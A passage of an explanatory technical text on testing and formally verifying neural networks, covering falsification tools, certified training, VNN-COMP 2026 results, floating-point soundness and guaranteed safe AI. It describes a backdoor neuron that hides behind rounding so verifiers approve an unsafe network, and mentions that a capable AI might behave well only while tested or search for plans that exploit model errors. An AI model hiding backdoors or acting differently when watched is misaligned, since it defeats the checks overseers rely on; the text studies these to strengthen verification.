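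GLLMPro, also new, uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and the robustness of earlier attempts. GPT-5's first suggestion exceeded the speed limit of 120 in all ten trials, while random testing failed to exceed it in 15,000 simulations. This is probably because GPT-5 could infer from the signal names that going fast requires pressing the throttle and leaving the brake alone. Results on the gear changes were mixed. GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing for fourth gear, but far fewer for second gear (14 compared with 74). The gearbox benchmark has been public for over a decade, so GPT-5 may have seen it during training.

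ForeSee addresses a weakness of robustness, which is that it compares quantities in different units. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 and its engine speed below 4,750 rpm, and a run reaches 110 and 3,000 rpm. The margins are 10 and 1,750, and robustness is the smaller of the two, so the optimiser tries to raise only the car's speed. If the car can't go faster than 115 but its engine can exceed 4,750 rpm, the search keeps trying to raise the speed, which can't break the limit. ForeSee avoids the comparison by choosing which part of the requirement to try to violate and learning from the results which choices work.

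Another tool, ARIsTEO, is designed for models where one simulation takes hours. It fits a fast approximate model to a few runs of the original, searches the approximation for failures, and checks each failure on the original. If the failure doesn't occur in the original, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the approximation.

Several requirements are of little use for comparing tools because random testing does well on them. Khandait and colleagues name no winner because no tool clearly outperforms all the others. The teams ran their own experiments, and some tuned their tools to each requirement. No tool found a violation for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The controller may be safe, or the search may have been too weak. The inputs in these benchmarks are simple signals such as pedal positions, so the results don't show how well the tools would find failures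 in a camera-based system.

One method, Part-X, also estimates the share of inputs that cause a violation. Its estimate for the second-gear version of the gear-change requirement can't be right. Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, after 67 simulations on average, yet its 95% upper confidence limit for the failing share was zero. Random testing found a violation after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues publish these figures without analysing them in depth. An engineer should check such a limit independently before using it as evidence of safety.

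### Retraining on counterexamples

Developers usually fix a failure by retraining the network, but if they add only the failing image to the training data, the network may learn little beyond that image. They can instead identify features that the failures in the error table share, generate many new images with those features, and retrain on the old and new data together. VerifAI supports this with a data augmentation function that analyses the error table. Developers then run the search again, because the retrained network may fail on different inputs.

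It is easy to overestimate the benefit. Suppose dim scenes with a car in the middle of the road make up 2% of traffic. The network misses the car in 60% of these scenes and in 3% of all others, so it misses 4.14% of cars overall. The table shows two possible outcomes of retraining:

| | Missed in the difficult scenes | Missed elsewhere | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 3% | 4.14% |
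| After, outcome A | 15% | 3.5% | 3.73% |
| After, outcome B | 15% | 4% | 4.22% |

A test on only the difficult scenes would show the same large improvement in both cases, but in outcome B the network has become slightly worse overall. The change may still be worthwhile if the difficult scenes are the ones that lead to crashes.

A convincing experiment reports accuracy on both ordinary and difficult scenes, using images not used in retraining. It also needs a second network, retrained on the same number of additional images chosen without regard to the failures, because the improvement might otherwise come from having more data. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

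Counterexamples are more powerful if the engine can also prove that none remain. Certificate functions such as barrier functions allow this. In the small braking example, where states with x1 < 0 are unsafe, suppose a learner looks for a barrier function of the form B = x1 − c·|x2|:

1. It tries c = 0. The verifier finds the same counterexample as before, x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.1.
2. It tries c = 0.5. The verifier finds x1 = 0.05, x2 = 0.1, where B is 0 and falls to −0.0125 in the next cycle.
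3. It tries c = 1, which gives the barrier function from before, and the verifier proves that the system is safe.

Ladner and colleagues include a similarly built benchmark of neural safety certificates for common control tasks. For each task, the developers provide one version after initial training and another after further tuning. Their software can use a verifier to guide this training. For a braking system that relies on camera images, training can't end with a complete check, because no verifier can check every scene a camera might record.

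### Certified training

Developers can train a network to be easy to verify, instead of waiting for counterexamples. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a wrong or uncertain answer. For a two-class classifier, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other.

Suppose the margin for an image is 2. An attack that may change each colour value slightly reduces it to 0.5, and interval arithmetic guarantees only that it can't fall below −3:

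| Margin | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| On the original image | 2 | 0.13 |
| Worst that the attack found | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Guaranteed by interval arithmetic | −3 | 3.05 |

Adversarial training uses the second row, which can underestimate the true worst-case loss because a stronger attack might reduce the margin further. Interval-bound training uses the third row, which can overestimate this loss but never underestimate it. The true worst-case loss therefore lies between 0.47 and 3.05.

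Computing the interval bound takes little more computation than running the network twice. A layer with weights W and constants b takes a box with centre c and radius r and outputs a box with centre W·c + b and radius |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. These steps have gradients almost everywhere, so ordinary training software can adjust the weights to improve the bound.

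The disadvantage is that the network has to satisfy a bound that may be far from its true maximum output. The small network's output never exceeds 2, so it already meets the limit of 2.5, but interval arithmetic only shows that y ≤ 4. If training can only scale the output, it must multiply it by 0.625 to bring the bound down to 2.5. This lowers the true maximum to 1.25, so the network loses more than a third of its output range unnecessarily. In a classifier, training to satisfy a loose bound reduces accuracy in the same way.

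Researchers have found that networks trained with tighter relaxations often turn out worse than those trained with intervals, apparently because the resulting loss is harder to minimise. This happens even though tighter bounds would seem to help. With the linear bound y ≤ 3, for example, a factor of 0.83 would be enough.

MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the two kinds of loss:

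loss = (1 − α)·(loss under attack) + α·(interval-bound loss)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. In the example, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 3.05 = 0.73, which lies within the range of possible worst-case losses. A small α gives the interval-bound loss less weight, so the network keeps more of its accuracy. But the interval bounds then stay loose, so proving robustness after training requires a stronger verifier.

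### What the certified networks achieve

VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark made from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The allowed change applies to each colour value, where one step is 1/255.

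| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

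Making the normal network robust to changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers its standard accuracy by 26 percentage points on the same kind of images. The full drop due to robustness is larger, since ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, although they usually have larger and more modern designs. Measuring the drop precisely would require training the same network without the interval loss.

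Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP are weak evidence about whether an interval loss improves accuracy. The one trained without the loss reached 59.78%, and the one trained with a weight of 0.01 on it reached 62.21%, but the second network also has an extra layer, uses smaller patches and was trained against smaller changes.

The timeouts also affect the conclusions. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, using nearly 35 days of computation without giving an answer. Some of these images may be robust, so the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out. That range is 66.04% to 72.62% for the normal CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy in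 the table is almost six points lower.

Kaulen argues that slow verification now holds back certified training, because better training has little practical value if nobody can prove the guarantees in a reasonable time. The figures support this for the wide network at 2/255. But at 8/255, faster verification could raise certified accuracy by less than 1.4 points, so most of the remaining loss there must come from the networks themselves.

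### Branch and bound during training

Splitting the input region makes interval bounds tighter, and a developer can do this during training as well as afterwards. For the small network, we can start with the whole input square, divide it into quarters, and then divide only the two quarters with the highest bounds into quarters again:

| Number of regions | Largest interval bound on y | Factor needed for y ≤ 2.5 |
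|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

With ten regions, simple intervals are enough to prove the property, so training no longer has to shrink the output.

CT-BaB applies this idea to neural controllers. It keeps a collection of input regions, trains the network on the bounds for all of them, and regularly splits the regions where the current network's bounds are worst. Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team used CT-BaB to train the controller and Lyapunov function in its benchmark for a quadrotor in two dimensions.

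The method suits controllers because they have few inputs and must meet their requirement across a large region. Image classifiers have too many inputs for it. Developers could split neurons instead, but the set of unstable neurons changes whenever the weights change, and developers would have to repeat the work for every image in every round of training.

### What training, testing and validation need

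An engine that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another:

| | Training | Testing | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How should the weights change? | How does the system fail? | Does the requirement hold? |
| Number of queries | Millions | Hundreds or thousands | Often one per requirement or test input |
| Useful result | A bound with a gradient | Diverse, realistic failures | A final answer with evidence |
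| Acceptable weakness | Loose bounds | No proof if the search finds nothing | Long running time |

Training relies on such simple bounds because it needs so many of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If training goes through them 100 times, it needs five million bounds, which would take 58 days at one second each. An engine for training must therefore process large batches on a GPU, and it must also return gradients. A loose bound makes the network worse than it could be, but it can't lead to a false claim of safety as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

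A hundred nearly identical crashes are little more useful for testing than one. An optimiser guided by robustness tends to return to a failure it has already found, so a test engine should also search across different kinds of scene. The ARCH-COMP results don't measure the variety of failures found, because each trial ends at the first violation. The scenes should also be realistic, because retraining a network on impossible scenes may reduce its accuracy on possible ones.

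Validation involves fewer questions, but other people must be able to rely on each answer. If the requirement is false, the engine should return an input that anyone can run to reproduce the violation, and if it is true, a proof or at least a result that a second tool can confirm. A timeout doesn't help the developer or the regulator, and a test campaign that found no failures can't replace the missing answer.

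## What does a "verified" answer guarantee?

An "unsat" answer means that no input in the region violates the property. For most verifiers, this applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. But the network in a car computes with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so many of its additions and multiplications round the result.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

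Single-precision numbers have 24 binary digits. They can represent 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but the next larger number is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ normally rounds back to 2²⁴, so the order of a sum matters:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Double precision has 53 binary digits and gives 1 both times, but it has the same problem at 2⁵³. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like these to show that a proof about the exact network may not hold for the deployed one. It also notes that parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

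An attacker can use this to hide a backdoor. Suppose we add a third neuron to the small network:

h3 = −2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁴ + 1

y = max(0, h1) + max(0, h2) + 10·max(0, h3)

In exact arithmetic h3 is 0, so y still never exceeds 2 and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. A program that adds the four numbers from left to right in single precision loses the −1 and gets h3 = 1, which makes the output 10 too high for every input. A verifier that computes in double precision also gets 0, so it doesn't detect the error.

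Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed versions correctly. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still describe a different network from the deployed one. Interval arithmetic with careful rounding helps if the verifier adds in the same order as the car. For h3, it then gives a range of −1 to 1, which reveals the danger, whereas adding −2²⁴ and 2²⁴ first gives exactly 0.

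Rounding can also invalidate results for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs for which a complete verifier had wrongly claimed that a pretrained network was robust. They conclude that a verifier must either model every rounding step, in the network and in the verifier's own code, or overestimate the error.

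For an ordinary network, the rounding error is usually tiny. Adding n numbers in any order in single precision gives an error of at most about (n − 1)/2²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. In the original small network, this bound is less than a millionth, far smaller than the gap of 0.5 between the true maximum of 2 and the limit. For h3, the same formula gives a bound of about 6, so a verifier using it would not approve the backdoored network. In a deep network, however, these error allowances add up from layer to layer, making the bounds looser.

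PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU. But Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of operations can vary. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, because its rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point error for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change.

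### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Suppose it is true that the small network's output y stays below 2.00005. One tool returns the input (1, 0), where y is 2, which is 0.00005 below the limit. Another returns (1.0001, 0), where y is above the limit but x1 is outside its allowed range.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance on all the constraints, so the organisers could have accepted both inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem being checked, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both have counted as correct.

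In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs, which ruled out (1.0001, 0). They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU and compared the output with the exact limit. If the output missed the limit by no more than 0.0001, they put the answer in a separate class. Answers in this class earned full points but could not be used to penalise a tool that had reported a proof.

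The new rule is better, but it still gives (1, 0) full points as a counterexample to a true property. The reference run also uses floating-point numbers, so it can't settle borderline cases for every computer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this and call the rule a compromise.

### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the regular track:

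| Tool | Number | Where | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP | Partly a bug in writing out counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | Not stated |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | Not stated |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Probably rounding |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu | Not stated |
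| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators | Probably "unsat" answers without a proof |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | Not stated |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Not stated |

These numbers combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more serious because they can lead engineers to deploy an unsafe system, while an invalid counterexample wastes their time. Agate is an unfinished tool that produced no valid counterexamples, so its high number mostly reflects missing or invalid ones. For NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the published totals don't show which kind of error occurred.

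The table can also miss false proofs, because the organisers penalise an "unsat" answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox searches for the largest and smallest outputs and answers "unsat" if none of those it found violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Under this rule, the competition still accepted 204 of them as proofs.

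ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs for vision transformers are a more important case. Marabou also reported proofs for 100% of a vision transformer benchmark in 2023. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. That is a good reason to check ACT's result before accepting it, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

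### Planting counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with known violations. To build each network, Zhou and colleagues choose a random input near the edge of the allowed region and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they train the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. These two goals conflict, so training also reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds to keep the network resistant to them.

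They then attack the finished network with much greater effort than a verifier would normally spend and keep only the violations that remain hidden. The result is 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Each network also comes with ten ordinary queries, which keep developers from assuming that every property is false. Any proof for a query with a hidden counterexample reveals a bug:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
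|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

An average pooling layer replaces each patch of an image with its mean. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the distance between neighbouring patches as equal to the patch size. When the two differed, the library computed bounds for the wrong layer without warning. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues reported it. Marabou's developers suspect that a fault in their tool comes from its interaction with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

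The shared fault shows why agreement between tools is weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT search differently, but here both relied on the same wrong bounds. SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA, so it could have given the same answer. Two tools provide independent evidence only if they share no library, solver or translation step that could cause the error.

Passing SoundnessBench is limited evidence of soundness too. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou couldn't run on the vision transformers, and a tool that times out on a query can't give a false proof for it. Adding support for a new kind of layer can also introduce a bug that none of the benchmark's 26 networks would reveal.

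### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When the verifier answers "unsat", it can output a proof for a much simpler program to check. The checker doesn't have to search, so its code can be short enough to inspect.

SAT solvers already do this by listing the clauses they learn. To check a clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and runs unit propagation, which must produce a conflict. The proof for the unsatisfiable four-clause formula in the CDCL explanation has two lines, the learned clause (x1) and the empty clause, which can never be true. Checking these lines reproduces the two conflicts from that example without any search.

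Such proofs can be huge. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle an open question about Pythagorean triples, and their proof took up about 200 terabytes.

Linear inequalities need a different kind of evidence. Farkas' lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each one by some number and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. The multipliers are the proof. For the small network without the backdoor, a search for y ≥ 2.5 with splits on h1 and h2 ends in three cases:

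| Case | Inequalities and their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 (×1), x1 ≤ 1 (×0.5), −x2 ≤ 1 (×0.5) | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ x1 + x2 (×1), x1 ≤ 1 (×1), x2 ≤ 1 (×1) | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 | y ≤ 2·x1 (×1), x1 ≤ 1 (×2) | y ≤ 2 |

Adding y ≥ 2.5 to any of these gives 2.5 ≤ 2. The checker does each sum and confirms that the three cases cover every input. It also checks where the first inequality in each row comes from. In the case h1 ≤ 0, for example, the inequality uses the upper line of the second ReLU. That line is valid only because h2 lies between −2 and 2, so the proof has to justify those limits too.

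The verifier can find the multipliers with ordinary floating-point numbers as long as the checker adds up the inequalities exactly, because errors in the search can then make a proof fail but can't make the checker accept a false one. If the last row's multiplier were 1.999999 instead of 2, 0.000001·x1 would be left over. Since x1 is at most 1, the sum would still give y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

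A proof grows with the number of cases. The hardest quadrotor proof with complete clipping needed about 1.5 billion cases. If each case took 100 eight-byte multipliers, the proof would fill 1.2 terabytes. A verifier can make the proof much smaller by recording only the splits, but the checker then needs its own solver to bound each case again, and people have to trust that solver too.

Researchers have tried several versions of this idea. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added Farkas multipliers to Marabou, which could then, with little extra running time, produce proofs for nearly all the ACAS Xu queries tested. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) deals with verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. One part of its proof shows that the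 simpler network meets the property, and the other shows that this carries over to the original. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) proposes a format based on the tree of activation patterns, so that different verifiers can write proofs for the same checker.

The checker can have bugs too. Remi Desmartin and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that the new version is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* also cites a robustness certifier that has itself been formally verified.

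VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. In 2026, the organisers accepted 1,982 "unsat" answers from α,β-CROWN without proofs. Requiring them would be the most useful change to the competition, because the organisers could check each "unsat" answer directly instead of looking for disagreements between tools. It would not solve the floating-point problem, however, because the network with the backdoor has a valid proof of y ≤ 2.5 in exact arithmetic.

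### What the proof is about

Even a checked proof about the exact deployed code covers only the environment in the model. The car from the hybrid automaton example starts braking 50 metres from an obstacle and stops after 40 metres. The proof that it stops in time is correct, but only for a dry road. If ice reduces the car's braking from 5 to 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

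Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose that engineers derive from the system the assumptions about the environment that its safety depends on, and monitor them during operation. Here the car would measure its deceleration while driving and slow down if the value fell below 5. This works only for assumptions that sensors can observe in time, and on ice the car may not get a reliable measurement until it is already braking for the obstacle.

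The property can also be wrong. A car that never moves satisfies "never hit an obstacle". So does one that brakes hard for every shadow, even though the truck behind may hit it. Engineers can add requirements, such as reaching the destination and braking gently when possible, but a verifier cannot identify the requirements they have missed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to far more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such systems from three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. These closely match the E, Φ and verifier of the braking example. The paper's co-authors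 include Seshia and Clark Barrett, a co-developer of Reluplex.

The main argument for the approach is that tests cover only the situations that testers think of. A very capable system might also behave well only while it is being tested. A proof covers every situation in the world model, whatever the system's reasons for acting. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, so people could let a powerful but untrusted AI write the proof and trust only the checker.

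The results for neural controllers and GPT-2 showed that the engines are far from being able to verify such a system directly. But the proposal doesn't require analyzing the large network. In the version that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency calls a gatekeeper, the AI proposes a plan or a small controller, and a separate program allows it only if it comes with a valid proof. The engine then only has to verify the plan or controller, which can be much simpler than the network that produced it.

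This moves the difficulty to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He argues that the most serious threats depend on systems such as human biology, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. For example, a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a reliable model of what it does in a human body.

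Supporters of the approach reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can allow more behaviours than are possible, as a reachable set does, and it can assign probabilities. But a probability computed from a model may be wrong if the model is wrong. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million, but we think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. We can then guarantee only that the chance of serious harm is below about 1%, and a better verifier can't lower that bound.

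In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to include this uncertainty in the guarantee. They weigh many theories about the world by the evidence, and judge an action by a theory that is both cautious and plausible. Suppose the evidence gives a 90% chance that the road is dry and a 10% chance that it is icy, and a manoeuvre leads to a crash 0.1% of the time on a dry road and 40% of the time on an icy one. The average risk is about 4%, but a cautious gatekeeper would use the 40% and block the manoeuvre. This handles doubt between known theories well, but it doesn't help if the true theory isn't among those considered, which is Dickson's worry.

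A capable AI could make such gaps more dangerous. If it searches through millions of plans for one that passes the check, it may find one that passes only because the model is wrong. A strong search can therefore select for random model errors that might otherwise rarely matter.

The case for guaranteed safe AI is therefore strongest where engineers already have good models and harmful outcomes are easy to define, as in aircraft control or chip design. It is much weaker for a general assistant that talks to people, since nobody has a model that predicts what a person will do after reading an answer. Better engines would make proofs easier in areas like aircraft control and chip design, but they would not provide the missing model of human behavior.
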